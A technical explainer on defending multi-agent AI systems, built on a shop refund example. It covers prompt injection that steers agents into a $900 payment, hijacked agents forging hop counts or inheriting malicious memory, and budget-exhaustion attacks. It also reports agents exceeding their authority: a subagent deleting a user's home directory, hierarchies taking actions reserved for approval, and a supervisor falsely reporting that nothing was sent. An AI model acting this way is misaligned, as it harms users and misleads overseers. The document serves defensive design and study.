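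### Who can use the key

The simplest arrangement is to store the Coordinator's secret key in a file that its own program can read. An attacker who can run code in that program can copy the key and keep signing orders from another machine, even after the shop has repaired the Coordinator. The attacks stop only when the Payments agent no longer accepts the key. Lun and colleagues also consider agents a poor place to store keys because they tend to leak what is in their context.

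A separate signing service can sign an agent's messages without giving the agent the key. AWS recommends its own key management service for this. Ghosh's signer can run under a different user account or on a different machine. It fills in the time and the one-use number itself, and it signs a message only if the named sender matches the agent and session making the request. A hijacked Reader therefore can't get a signature in the Coordinator's name. The signer can also reject requests from an agent that the shop has put on hold, and the software keeps a record of every message it signs.

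None of this stops a steered Coordinator, because it is entitled to use the service. If it has accepted the $900 from the Reader's summary, it submits a $900 order in its own name, and the service signs it. Ghosh leaves it to the receiver to check a message's claims. The shop could have its signing service refuse orders for the wrong amount, but the service would then need the same order data as the gateway.

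AWS suggests alarms for unusual activity, such as signing requests from an agent that should only check signatures, or a sudden rise in signing volume. These might catch a hijacked Reader or an agent stuck in a loop. They are unlikely to catch the $900 order, which is one request from an agent that signs refunds every day.

A signing service is also an attractive target. In Ghosh's design, the service signs all its agents' messages with one key, so anyone who obtained the key could impersonate any of them. If the key leaked, receivers would have to stop accepting it, and honest agents would have to get new signatures for messages still in transit. A separate key for each agent would limit the damage from one leaked key, but an attacker who took over the service could use them all.

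### What a valid signature proves

When an order passes every check, this shows that someone with access to the Coordinator's key signed exactly these bytes. It also shows that the order was meant for the Payments agent, belongs to this session, is at most a few minutes old and hasn't already been accepted. The checks don't show whether the amount is correct, whether the manager would agree to it or whose words led the Coordinator to write the order.

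Ghosh put together 712 deceptive messages, including invented test results, false claims of approval and replays, and counted how many each method accepted.

| What the receiver checks | Deceptive messages accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 |
| Signed A2A agent cards | 712 |
| RFC 9421 signatures, with replay checks | 682 |
| Only the signature from Ghosh's signing service | 643 |

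Ghosh was promoting a rival protocol, chose the types of deception himself and modelled the A2A card and RFC 9421 checks from their specifications, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The pattern is still what one would expect. The RFC 9421 receiver caught only replays, because the deceptive sender held its own key and could sign any message. The receiver in the last row caught forged signatures, because the sender couldn't use the signing service's key, but it didn't check for replays and accepted all 50.

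A signed $900 order would at least help the shop investigate. If the Reader also signs its summaries and the shop keeps them, an investigator can show that the Coordinator ordered the payment and that the $900 figure was already in the Reader's summary. To refuse the payment, the Payments agent, or a check on its side, would need that history before the money moved.

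## Limiting hops and transactions in a session

Hop budgets and transaction budgets limit how many messages one request can lead to. An allow-list and signatures only let the shop check each message individually. If the Coordinator asked the Reader about the same email ten thousand times, every request would match the allow-list and carry a valid signature.

### Hop limits in older networks

Network engineers introduced hop limits to stop loops. Every internet packet carries a number called its time to live, which starts at 255 or less. Each router that forwards the packet subtracts one, and when the number reaches zero, the router discards the packet. If a fault makes two routers send a packet back and forth, they discard it after at most 255 hops.

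The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which sets up internet phone calls, has a similar counter called Max-Forwards, with a recommended starting value of 70. But a SIP server can also fork a request, forwarding it to several addresses at once, for example to ring a desk phone and a mobile. *RFC 5393* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack that exploits forking. Two servers hold two addresses each, and every address forwards to both addresses on the other server, so the number of requests doubles at each hop. By the time Max-Forwards runs out, one call has produced 2^71 − 1 requests, or more than two billion trillion.

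Engineers tried a version of this attack at a test event, on servers that allowed only 20 hops. The servers flooded one another with traffic for several hours, and a few rebooted and rejoined the attack. At that rate, the attack would have taken almost ten days to finish.

A lower Max-Forwards value would shrink the attack, but Sparks and colleagues rejected this because legitimate calls might no longer reach their destinations. Instead, they required any server that forks a request to check that the request isn't looping back through it, which cuts the two-server attack to 14 requests. An attacker with ten addresses that all forward to one another could still cause 9,864,100 requests, because a request can visit many addresses before it repeats one. Sparks and colleagues therefore also limited the number of branches that can be active at the same time.

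One agent can give work to several others. A hop limit controls how long each line of work can get, but the total amount of work also depends on how many lines there are.

### Four kinds of cap

The shop can cap four things in a session. The figures below for an honest refund assume that the Coordinator's model runs five times, once before each of its four requests and once to finish. They also assume that each of the other agents runs its model twice and uses one tool.

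| Cap | What it counts | Honest refund |
|---|---|---|
| Chain depth | How many times agents pass work down in one line | 1 |
| Agents started | New agents created during the session | 0 |
| Calls | Model calls and tool calls by all the agents | 17 |
| Money or tokens | The price of the model calls and any money the agents pay out | $120 plus the model calls |

A depth cap doesn't stop an agent that keeps repeating a step by itself. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* recounts such a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop, without any attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 API calls (requests to other software) in under an hour. The loop ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions. The calls cost a little over $3 each on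 average, so a cap of 25 calls would have stopped the agent after roughly $83.

A cap on calls still leaves the cost uncertain because some calls are much larger than others. Microsoft, in a description of its cost-control tool TokenOps, gives the price of a session as the sum over all calls of:

input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

When an agent adds each result to its next prompt, each step costs more than the last, even if the number of steps stays within the cap. Microsoft therefore uses separate limits on steps, simultaneous calls and total cost.

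The shop also needs to cap the total its agents pay customers in a session. If the gateway only refuses individual refunds above $200, an attacker could collect $900 in five payments of $180. With a $200 limit on the whole session, only the first payment would go out.

### Refusing work that goes too deep

Reyn's *Multi-agent config*, the settings page for a system that runs agents, describes a depth limit. The user's request has depth 0, the first message from one agent to another has depth 1, and each further delegation adds one. The default limit is 3. If an agent tries to send a message at depth 4, Reyn refuses it, returns an error to the sender and logs the refusal. Any agent further up the chain that is waiting for an answer gets an error after 60 seconds by default, so a refusal doesn't leave it waiting forever.

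Even this simple rule can be ambiguous. By Reyn's definition, the default limit of 3 should let agent A pass work to B, B to C, and C to D, because the last message has depth 3. But in Reyn's example, the limit stops the work before it reaches D, which would be correct only if the user's message to A counted as a hop. Anyone who relies on such a limit should test it with a chain one hop longer than it should allow.

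Systems also differ in whether they count replies. A depth counter usually goes up when an agent delegates and stays the same when it receives a reply. In the refund example, the Coordinator's requests to all four agents would have depth 1, even though the session contains at least eight messages.

### Carrying the counter in the message

If agents run on different machines or belong to different companies, there may be no single program that can track the whole chain. Each message can then carry the hop count, as in SIP. The Coordinator might write "2 hops left" in its request to a courier company's agent, which would write "1 hop left" when it passed the work on.

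A hop budget works when every agent correctly lowers the count by one, but a hijacked agent can write any number. Its signature doesn't help, because it can sign the false number. To detect a false count, the next agent needs a copy of the signed request that the hijacked agent received, to check that the count has gone down by one. Agents further along need the whole chain of requests, back to the start of the session.

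Even a complete chain limits only how many hops an attack can travel. A hijacked agent could attach the same incoming request to a hundred outgoing ones, each with the correct hop count. The agents that receive them can't tell how many other requests were sent unless they compare the requests they received.

The hop count can also disappear when work moves between protocols. Sparks and colleagues warn that if a call passes from SIP into the ordinary telephone network and back, the gateways may lose its history, and neither hop limits nor loop checks can then stop it from circling. Agents could have the same problem. If the Coordinator used MCP to call a tool that started another agent over A2A, a counter in the A2A messages might reset.

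### Keeping a ledger for the session

The alternative is a session ledger, a single record outside the agents that every call must update. It can cover all four caps, and an agent can't change it by writing a false number in a message. SAGA's access tokens limit requests between one pair of agents, whereas a ledger can count requests across every pair in the session.

The record has to be shared, as Microsoft found when it tested TokenOps. A research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate programs with a joint budget of $2. Each counted only its own spending, so together they could spend $4 without failing a check. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count into one ledger that both agents used.

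The ledger should also set money aside before a call begins:

```
before a call, in one indivisible step:
    refuse if the session has no calls left
    refuse if the call's highest possible cost exceeds the money left
    subtract one call and that highest cost

after the call:
    add back the part of the cost that the call didn't use
```

LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a looser session limit. LiteLLM is a gateway between agents and the companies that provide models. In its example, an agent may make 25 model calls and spend $5 per session, after which the gateway returns an error. LiteLLM checks a session's total spending before each call and adds the call's cost afterwards, so a session can slightly exceed its limit, as in the sample error message, which shows spending of $5.0032. The excess could be much larger when calls run at the same time. If a session had spent $4.95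 and started 20 calls at 25 cents each, all 20 could pass the check and bring the total to $9.95.

Strict checking adds a delay when agents run in separate programs, because TokenOps has to read the shared ledger over the network before each call. By default, it avoids this delay by reading a local copy and correcting the shared total just after the call. That is reasonable for controlling model costs, where a few extra cents don't matter, but the strict check is worth the delay for the shop's payments.

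A ledger also works only if each call is matched to the right session. In LiteLLM, the caller supplies the session's identifier. An administrator can make the gateway refuse calls without one, but a hijacked agent could invent a new identifier and start with a full budget. The shop should have its gateway or signing service fill in the identifier so agents can't choose it. LiteLLM's counters expire after an hour by default, which may give a longer session a second budget. LiteLLM also sets limits per agent, so the shop should check whether two agents in the same session share one budget or get $5 each.

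An attacker may also get around a session's budget by planting an instruction in an agent's memory for a later session, which will have its own budget.

### Dividing a budget among agents

A ledger for the whole session still lets one agent use up the entire budget. To prevent this, each agent can get its own share when it receives its task. Suppose the manager's session starts with 25 calls. The Coordinator keeps 10 and gives 5 to the Reader, 4 to the Records agent and 3 each to the Payments agent and the Mailer. If the customer's email tells the Reader to open a hundred web pages, the Reader has to stop after 5 calls, and the other agents still have their shares.

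In general, a parent with a budget of B keeps some amount r and gives its children b₁, b₂ and so on, under the condition that:

r + b₁ + b₂ + … ≤ B

If every child divides its share by the same rule, the parent and all its descendants can't make more than B calls in total, however many agents they start. If each agent instead inherited the parent's limit of 25, the Coordinator and its four helpers could make 125 calls. The ledger has to subtract a child's share before the child starts, or a parent could assign the same calls to two children.

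This rule also limits the depth of a chain of agents. Every agent needs at least one call to do anything, so a chain can't contain more working agents than the session has calls.

When a child finishes, its unused calls can go back to the parent. For example, if the Reader uses 3 of its 5 calls, it returns 2. The ledger must not return the 3 it used, or the cap would only limit how much work happens at once. SIP's limit on branches deliberately limits only simultaneous work. A server with an allowance of 60 might forward a call along two branches with 30 each, and when one branch ends, all 30 become available again. Sparks and colleagues considered not returning them, which would have capped the total, but rejected the idea because they expected it to break existing phone systems. The shop can use the stricter rule because it has only one kind of request to support.

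It is hard to predict how many calls each child will need. If a customer sends six attachments, five calls are too few even for a Reader that is working properly. The Reader could request more, but so could a hijacked one, so ordinary code should decide how many extra calls to allow, up to a fixed maximum.

### How many agents a limit allows

Some systems let agents create new agents while they work, and the numbers can then grow very quickly. If every agent can have b children and the tree can be d levels deep, the number of descendants is:

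b + b² + … + b^d

If each agent creates 5 children, a depth limit of 5 allows 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 agents below the first one, while a limit of 2 allows 5 + 25 = 30. At a depth of 5, four-fifths of these agents are on the last level, so lowering the limit by even one level greatly reduces the total.

By default, OpenClaw lets agents start other agents down to depth 5, with up to 5 active children each. An administrator can set the depth from 1 to 5 and the limit on children from 1 to 20. At the highest settings, the formula gives 3,368,420 descendants.

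OpenClaw's child limit counts only active children. When one finishes, its parent can start another, so 3,905 is the most that can exist at once under the default settings, and a long session could create more in total. OpenClaw also limits how many children can run simultaneously, to 8 by default. In the September 2026 documentation, this limit covered the whole system, but by October it applied separately to each agent session that starts children. Because each session can have only 5 active children by default, the limit of 8 no longer has any effect unless an administrator changes one of the settings.

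OpenClaw applies its depth limit in a way that is well suited to containing an attack. Agents at the lowest level don't get the tool for starting other agents, so an injected instruction can't make them use it. If an administrator lowers the limit while agents are running, those agents lose the tool too. Cancelling an agent also cancels all its descendants, although the administrator should check that they have stopped.

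The size of the tree matters more if child agents start out compromised. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) showed on a standard OpenClaw installation that a new agent can inherit malicious instructions along with its parent's memory. The researchers confirmed the weakness with models from five other companies, so they attribute it to how the framework passes on memory, not to any particular model. If every child inherits the instructions, one compromised agent could have 3,905 compromised descendants.

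### How far an attack might spread

An attack that has to persuade each agent separately won't always succeed. A simple branching model, like those used for diseases, shows how the number of contacts and the hop limit work together. Suppose each compromised agent contacts c new agents and has a chance p of compromising each one, independently of the others. On average, it compromises R = c × p agents. The expected number of further infections within h hops is:

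R + R² + … + R^h

If each agent has 4 contacts and a 0.3 chance of passing the attack to each one, it spreads the attack to an average of 1.2 others (R = 1.2). The expected number of further agents reached is 1.2 + 1.44, or about 2.6, within 2 hops and about 8.9 within 5. With 2 contacts, R is 0.6 and each hop adds fewer agents than the one before, so the total stays below 1.5 however long the chain gets. Using an allow-list to reduce contacts can therefore do more to contain an attack than limiting hops, which matters most when R is above 1.

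The 0.3 is an illustration, and the assumption of independence is probably too optimistic. If all the agents use the same model, a text that works on one is more likely to work on the rest. In the extreme case, the attack would have a 30 percent chance of compromising every agent it reached and a 70 percent chance of compromising none. Each agent's chance of being compromised would still be 0.3, but the expected totals would be very different.

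| Contacts per agent | How agents respond | Expected infections within 2 hops | Within 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Independently | 2.6 | 8.9 |
| 4 | All or none | 6.0 | 409.2 |
| 2 | Independently | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | All or none | 1.8 | 18.6 |

The hop limit helps far more in the all-or-none case, because nothing else slows the attack once it works. Using different models for different agents should make the attack's success at each agent more independent, although weaker models could raise its average chance of success.

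The model assumes there are always new agents to infect. The shop has only four other agents, so it can't have 8.9 further infections. The calculation is more relevant to open networks, or to systems that create agents as they run.

### Attacks that fit within the budget

The $900 instruction needs only two hops. The first is the Reader's reply, so a counter that ignores replies never rises above 1, and any limit that lets the Coordinator delegate also allows the attack. Counting replies doesn't help, because the legitimate refund follows the same route, and any limit that blocks the attack blocks the refund too. The attack on OMNI-LEAK's office assistant was just as short.

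We found no experiment that changes only the hop limit and measures how many attacks between agents succeed. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) came closest, but it limited how many turns a single agent could take. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and had 20 office tasks, such as finding a report or checking a calendar. One of its tools returned a planted instruction along with its normal output, for example to email the data to an outside address.

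| Turn limit | Instruction in first tool's output | In second tool's output | In third tool's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| 7 | 65% | 20% | 10% |

The only difference between the limits comes from one trial out of 20. (A summary diagram in the paper gives 10 percent for the first tool under the limit of 3, but the detailed results and the text both give 60.) In a typical successful attack, the agent read the instruction on its first turn and obeyed it on its second, so even the limit of 3 left a turn to spare. The honest tasks involved at most three tools, so none of the limits was tight. Rashidi's results are good evidence that a generous cap won't stop a short attack, but they don't show what a tight one would do.

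Attacks succeeded less often when the injected instruction came later, mainly because the agent often finished before reaching it. When the instruction was in the second tool's output, the agent finished before reaching it in 13 of 20 trials. A Reader that opens only the email it needs is less likely to read an injection, so a small reading budget might help a little, even though the turn limits made no difference here.

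Budgets are more promising against attacks that need many messages or payments, such as self-copying prompts and theft in small amounts. A limit of five messages per task would have cut short the exchange in Unit 42's first session smuggling attack, though a better attacker might get the same information with fewer questions.

### When a budget runs out

A tight budget will sometimes stop legitimate work. The shop could run a few hundred ordinary refunds, record how many calls each takes and set the limit slightly above the highest count. Unusual refunds will still exceed it, so a person has to be able to approve more calls.

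Stopping in the middle of a refund can also cause harm. If the session runs out of calls just after the Payments agent sends $120, the Mailer can't confirm the refund, and the manager may think it failed and start again. The payment tool's check for an earlier refund of order 81 would prevent a second payment. The shop can avoid the confusion by reserving the Mailer's 3 calls at the start, or by refusing to start a payment unless the session has enough calls left to finish.

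To avoid stopping a session suddenly, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model when the session has spent about 80 percent of its budget. It also instructs the agent to answer from the information it already has. In Microsoft's own test of 27 runs, these and other TokenOps controls reduced the average cost from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and increased the number of runs that finished within budget from 18 to 26. Microsoft acknowledges that a cost limit doesn't check whether an answer is right.

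But switching models could create a security problem. In OMNI-LEAK's tests, GPT-4.1 mini was much easier to attack than GPT-4.1. A customer could send an email long enough to push the session over the 80 percent mark, and a weaker model would then read the part containing the injection. The shop would be safer if its Reader stopped and asked for help instead of switching.

Attackers can also use up a budget on purpose. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports a warning from Forcepoint, which sells security products, that one simple request can cause tens or hundreds of operations, and that attackers could exploit this to run up costs. In the shop, a customer could email 300 links and ask the Reader to check them all. With a separate budget for each session, the customer would mostly delay their own refund. If all refunds shared one daily budget, the same email could stop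 everyone's refunds. The shop might still want a daily limit to contain a fault like the accounting agent's, but it should also limit how much of that budget any one customer can use.

Session budgets don't stop the largest thefts of this kind. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes criminals who steal companies' keys to paid models and resell the access. One thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. The thief called the models directly, so a limit on the victim's agent sessions would have had no effect. The shop also needs a spending limit on each key, set with the model provider.

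## Passing a user's authority down a chain of agents

A session budget limits how much the agents can spend, but it doesn't show whether anybody approved a particular payment. The signature on an order from the Coordinator proves that the Coordinator sent it. But the Coordinator sends orders for every manager, so the payment side also needs to check which manager's authority the order carries and what that manager approved.

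Models are poor judges of delegated authority. Zhu and colleagues gave Claude and Nemotron models claims that came with authenticated, delegated authority. These credentials increased how often the models chose protected actions, such as payments, by 33 to 42 percentage points when the claim was false and by a similar amount when it was true. Because the credentials didn't help the models tell true claims from false ones, ordinary code should check the authority.

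### Three ways to pass on authority

When the manager logs in, she gets an access token, a signed file that shows what its holder may do. The Coordinator could forward this token to every agent. The token would show the payment tool that a manager was behind the request, but it may also let its holder refund any order or change prices, so a hijacked Reader with a copy could do everything the manager can.

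Alternatively, each agent could use its own standing rights. The manager's token is then not passed on, but the Payments agent is left as a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how standing rights can cause harm even without an attacker. In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced this to an agent that had full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised.

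The safer option is to pass on a narrowed permission, which covers only the task and names the person who approved it.

### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth is the standard that lets people give an app access to, say, their calendar without sharing a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends it so that a program can trade one token for another. The program sends an authorization server the user's token, called the subject token, and can add a token for the agent that will act, called the actor token. It also states which service it wants to use and for what. The server checks the request and issues a new token, which can grant less access than the old one.

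The new token can allow either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, it identifies only the manager, so whoever receives it can't tell the agent from her. With delegation, it identifies both the manager and the agent acting for her. According to Descope, a company that sells login software, a subject token alone produces impersonation, while adding an actor token allows delegation. The manager's token can also specify in advance who may exchange it, so the shop could permit only the Coordinator to do so.

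After two exchanges, the record of who acts for whom might look like this:

```
{"sub": "manager-12",
 "act": {"sub": "payments",
         "act": {"sub": "coordinator"}}}
```

The Payments agent is acting for manager 12, as the Coordinator did before it. Under RFC 8693, the outermost agent, here the Payments agent, is the only agent a service considers when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier agents are listed only for information.

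The Reader doesn't appear in the delegation record, even if its summary supplied the $900 figure, because it only answered a question and never acted for the manager on the payment. The record shows who passed authority to whom, so it can leave out an agent whose words shaped the request.

Two details of the standard are easy to get wrong. The server should make programs prove their identity before an exchange, because otherwise anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others. A request that lists several permissions and several services covers every permission at every service, so the shop should request a separate token for each service.

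### Narrowing the refund

The manager approves a refund of at most $200 on order 81, to be made within one hour. The shop can then narrow this permission in steps.

| Step | Permission | What ordinary code checks |
|---|---|---|
| The manager approves | Order 81, at most $200, one hour | The manager may approve a refund of this size |
| The Coordinator exchanges the approval | Order 81, at most $120, only to the account on record, same expiry, valid only at the Payments agent | The approval is valid, and the order database shows $120 due and the customer's account |
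| The Payments agent exchanges that token | The same limits, but valid only at the payment tool and for five minutes | The request comes from the Payments agent and asks for nothing wider |
| The payment tool receives the order | None | The order fits every limit in the token |

The authorization server takes the $120 and the account from the order database, never from the Coordinator's message. If the Coordinator's model supplied them, a Coordinator steered by an attacker would receive a valid token for the attacker's account. The payment tool also has to reject the manager's original approval, or the Coordinator could use that instead of the narrower token.

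Each restriction stops a different version of the attack:

| Attempted payment | Manager's approval alone | With the $120 limit | With the recorded account too |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 to the attacker's account | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| $200 to the attacker's account | Paid | Refused | Refused |
| $120 to the attacker's account | Paid | Paid | Refused |
| $200 to the customer's recorded account | Paid | Refused | Refused |
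| $120 on a different order | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| $120 two hours later | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| $120 to the recorded account, twice | Paid twice | Paid twice | Paid twice |

The manager's limit stops the $900 refund, but without the account restriction the attacker can ask for $200 instead. Lowering the limit to the exact amount due still lets $120 go to the wrong account. Stopping the request in the last row requires the payment tool's separate check for an earlier refund on the order.

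The account restriction also depends on the record being correct. If customers can edit their refund account online, someone who breaks into a customer's profile can change the account before the refund. Refunding the card that paid for the order is safer.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Token exchange requires a trip to the server for every new permission. Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, avoid this by letting whoever holds a token add restrictions to it. They use the HMAC, the shared-key code that can also protect messages. The server starts with a secret key and feeds each result into the next step:

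```
s0 = HMAC(secret key, "approval 5512")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "order is 81")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount is at most $200")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "expires at 10:30")
```

The Coordinator receives the four lines of text and s3. To narrow the permission, it calculates s4 = HMAC(s3, "amount is at most $120") and passes on all five lines and s4, but not s3. The payment tool has the secret key, so it can repeat the calculation and compare the result with s4. It then checks that the payment meets every restriction. The Payments agent can't remove the $120 limit because it would need s3, and nobody knows a practical way to calculate it from s4.

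Because every restriction has to hold, adding one can never widen the permission. If somebody added "amount is at most $500", the $120 limit would still apply.

But because the payment tool holds the shared key, anyone who breaks into it can create new approvals. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs the first block of the token, which includes a fresh public key, and gives the holder the matching secret key. The holder uses that key to sign the next block of restrictions, which contains another fresh public key, and so on. The payment tool can check the whole chain with only the issuer's public key.

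In both designs, the holder decides whether to narrow the token. Narrowing protects the shop from agents further down the chain but not from the Coordinator, which still has the wider version. If the customer's email has manipulated the Coordinator, the Coordinator can pass on the $200 permission unchanged. The server should therefore restrict the token to the recorded account before the Coordinator gets it, leaving only the amount to narrow later.

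### Drafts for transactions and agents

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, is working on a token that each program in a task passes on unchanged. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a service that issues a signed token containing the user's identity and the details of one transaction. In its example, the token covers an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares and lasts six minutes. For the refund, the token would contain order 81, $120 and the recorded account, and a Coordinator that had accepted the $900 couldn't alter those details.

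If every agent receives the same token, the Reader also receives the payment details. The token doesn't prove who is presenting it, and Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid programs from using it as proof of identity, so the payment tool must separately check that the caller is the Payments agent. The token also doesn't prevent replay, so the receiver needs a record of used transaction numbers, as it does for signed messages.

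A program can ask for a replacement token, which may permit fewer actions than the original but never more. The service must keep the same user and transaction number in the new token.

Tulshibagwale and colleagues published revision 11 on 30 July 2026. By 21 August, the IETF's OAuth working group had reached consensus on it and planned to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December. It is therefore nearly complete but not yet a standard.

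Work on agents is at an earlier stage. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes a token that keeps the user and the original agent fixed, while the token service updates the current agent and a hop count at each handover. This would stop a hijacked agent from writing a false hop count, which is one weakness of keeping the count in messages. The agent might still pass on its old token without asking for a replacement, so the receiver should check that the token names the calling agent.

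*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026) proposes a common format for recording agents that act for people, because existing standards offer no consistent way to do so. The format has separate fields for the registered software, the person who authorised the action and the agent carrying it out. Both proposals are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which have no IETF endorsement. Each was due to expire in November 2026 unless its author renewed it.

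### Do restrictions survive delegation?

In many systems, the only record of what the user approved is a sentence in the request, which each agent rewrites for the next. Xu and colleagues tested how often limits on that approval survive the rewriting when nobody is attacking. They wrote 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance and healthcare. Each task asked agents to prepare something but reserved certain actions for later approval. For example, agents had to check payments to suppliers and draft a batch, but not pay anyone. The agents had the tools for the reserved actions as well as the ones they needed.

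Xu and colleagues ran the tasks with one agent, with groups of two to eight equal agents, and with hierarchies that had one to three levels of supervisors above the workers. Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4 percent of tasks and the groups of equals in 0.7 percent, but the hierarchies did so in 11.7 percent. The rate rose from 2.7 percent with one level of supervisors to 19.8 percent with three. The hierarchies also completed 97.1 percent of tasks, compared with 86.1 percent for the groups of equals.

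Depth may not be the whole explanation. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the three-level hierarchy made about 90 tool calls per task and the one-level hierarchy made about 19, so the deeper hierarchy had many more chances to make a mistake.

In one of the failures, the user wanted a nurse to review a child's immunisation record before anything went to the school. The top supervisor passed this instruction on correctly, but the supervisor below it forwarded an empty message. A worker reconstructed the task without the restriction and sent the record to the school, and a second worker sent it again. The top supervisor then told the user that nothing had been sent.

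The rate also depended on which models were combined. Agents took reserved actions in 1.0 percent of tasks when every agent was GPT-5.6 Sol, in about 9.4 percent when every agent was the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, and in 24.9 percent when Sol was at the top and Nano below. Sol often weakened or dropped the restriction when it restated the task. Sol workers rarely took the reserved action anyway, but Nano workers were more likely to. The Sol-only figures are less precise than the rest because the paper's token totals imply that those runs covered 200 tasks, not the stated 600.

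#### Two ways to keep the restriction

Xu and colleagues compared two defences. The first, Source, derives rules from the user's original request, stores them outside the agents and checks every tool call against them. The second, Chain, starts with the same rules but passes them from agent to agent. At each handover, a language model that hasn't seen the original request can tighten the rules, but ordinary code stops it from loosening them.

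The table covers all the multi-agent arrangements together. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of tasks with a reserved action, and the last two give the change in completed tasks, in percentage points.

| Models | No defence | Source | Chain | Completion with Source | Completion with Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5 | 5.1 | 0.0 | +0.7 | −6.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 | −1.9 | −29.3 |
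| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | +1.1 | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 5.2 | 0.2 | −4.1 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −1.2 | −8.0 |
| Sol leading Nano | 12.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −4.5 | −36.3 |

Chain prevented almost every reserved action, but it also blocked up to 54.5 percent of the calls that the tasks required. The models couldn't predict what agents further down would need, so they tightened the rules too much.

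The test probably understates how well Source works. Source asked for confirmation when it was unsure, and the test automatically approved every request. When Xu and colleagues rescored the same runs as if the user had refused every time, reserved actions fell to at most 0.1 percent of tasks, while completion dropped by up to another 5.8 points.

These results favour checking against the original request, but they aren't evidence against macaroons or Biscuit themselves. Chain never loosened a rule, but it failed because a model had to guess how far to tighten, whereas the shop can look up the amount and the account. The experiment included no prompt injection, so it doesn't show how well either defence would work against the customer's email.

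### Turning a request into exact permissions

Most requests are vaguer than a refund, which has an order number and an amount. To build the rules for Source, a separate model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It gives each tool a scope and marks it as allowed now, allowed only after approval, or banned. For the supplier payments, agents could draft the batch immediately but had to wait for approval before paying. The model also banned searching the company's policy manual, although a careful accountant might want to search it.

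Before each call, the system checks whether the details fit the scope, using another model where the answer isn't obvious. It refuses the call if they clearly don't fit and asks the user if the answer is uncertain. Source allowed 95.4 to 99.1 percent of the required calls and stopped at least 98 percent of attempts at reserved actions.

But these tasks stated their limits clearly. If the manager just writes "settle order 81", she may not have decided whether that includes return postage or a voucher as an apology. Interpreting the instruction narrowly will mean interrupting her with questions, while interpreting it broadly will let an attacker do more.

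The model that writes the rules never sees the customer's email, which protects it from the hidden instruction, but the model that checks the calls sees their details, which could include the customer's words. The shop should therefore have the manager enter the order number and maximum refund in a form, and use ordinary code to compare them with the payment.

### Expiry and withdrawn approval

Suppose the manager finds a fraud warning ten minutes after approving the refund and withdraws her approval. The tokens that the agents have already obtained with it may still work. Under RFC 8693, a token exchange is a single event that creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. A server can cancel the new token when the old one is cancelled, but the RFC leaves this to each implementation.

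Short token lifetimes limit the problem. If the Payments agent's token lasts five minutes and the server checks for withdrawal before issuing a new one, the token can outlive the approval by at most five minutes. For payments, the tool could also look up the approval number just before sending the money. This lookup would work with macaroons and Biscuit too, but it would require the call to a central service that they were designed to avoid.

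Short lifetimes cause trouble when a task takes longer than expected. If the shop waits three days for the customer to return the goods, the manager's one-hour approval will have expired. A week-long approval would last long enough, but an attacker would also have a week to use it. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow a replacement transaction token to last longer than the original, but only if the program requests it before the original expires. They recommend limiting the number of replacements so that a short-lived token doesn't become a long-lived one.

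The shop can avoid most of this by asking the manager to approve the refund after the goods arrive, since reading the email and waiting for the parcel don't require permission to spend money. One hour is then enough, and until the manager approves the refund, the agents have no payment permission for an attacker to misuse.

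## Checking where an instruction came from

The payment tool can refuse $900 because the order database holds the right figure, but many requests can't be checked against a record. Suppose the Coordinator tells the Mailer to send a copy of the customer's order history to a second email address. The manager may have wanted this, or the request may have come from a hidden line in the customer's email. The message and its signature look the same either way, so the shop has to know who the request originally came from.

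The shop can show the model the recorded source of an instruction and rely on the model to act accordingly, or it can have ordinary code track the source and decide what each model may see and do.

### Telling the model who wrote what

Developers can train a model to rank the sources of its instructions. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared language models to an operating system that runs every program, even a stranger's, with full privileges. It proposed training models to defer to the higher-ranked source when two instructions conflict. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues give OpenAI's current order, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and tool, where "tool" covers anything a tool returns. They trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between these levels, and its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent.

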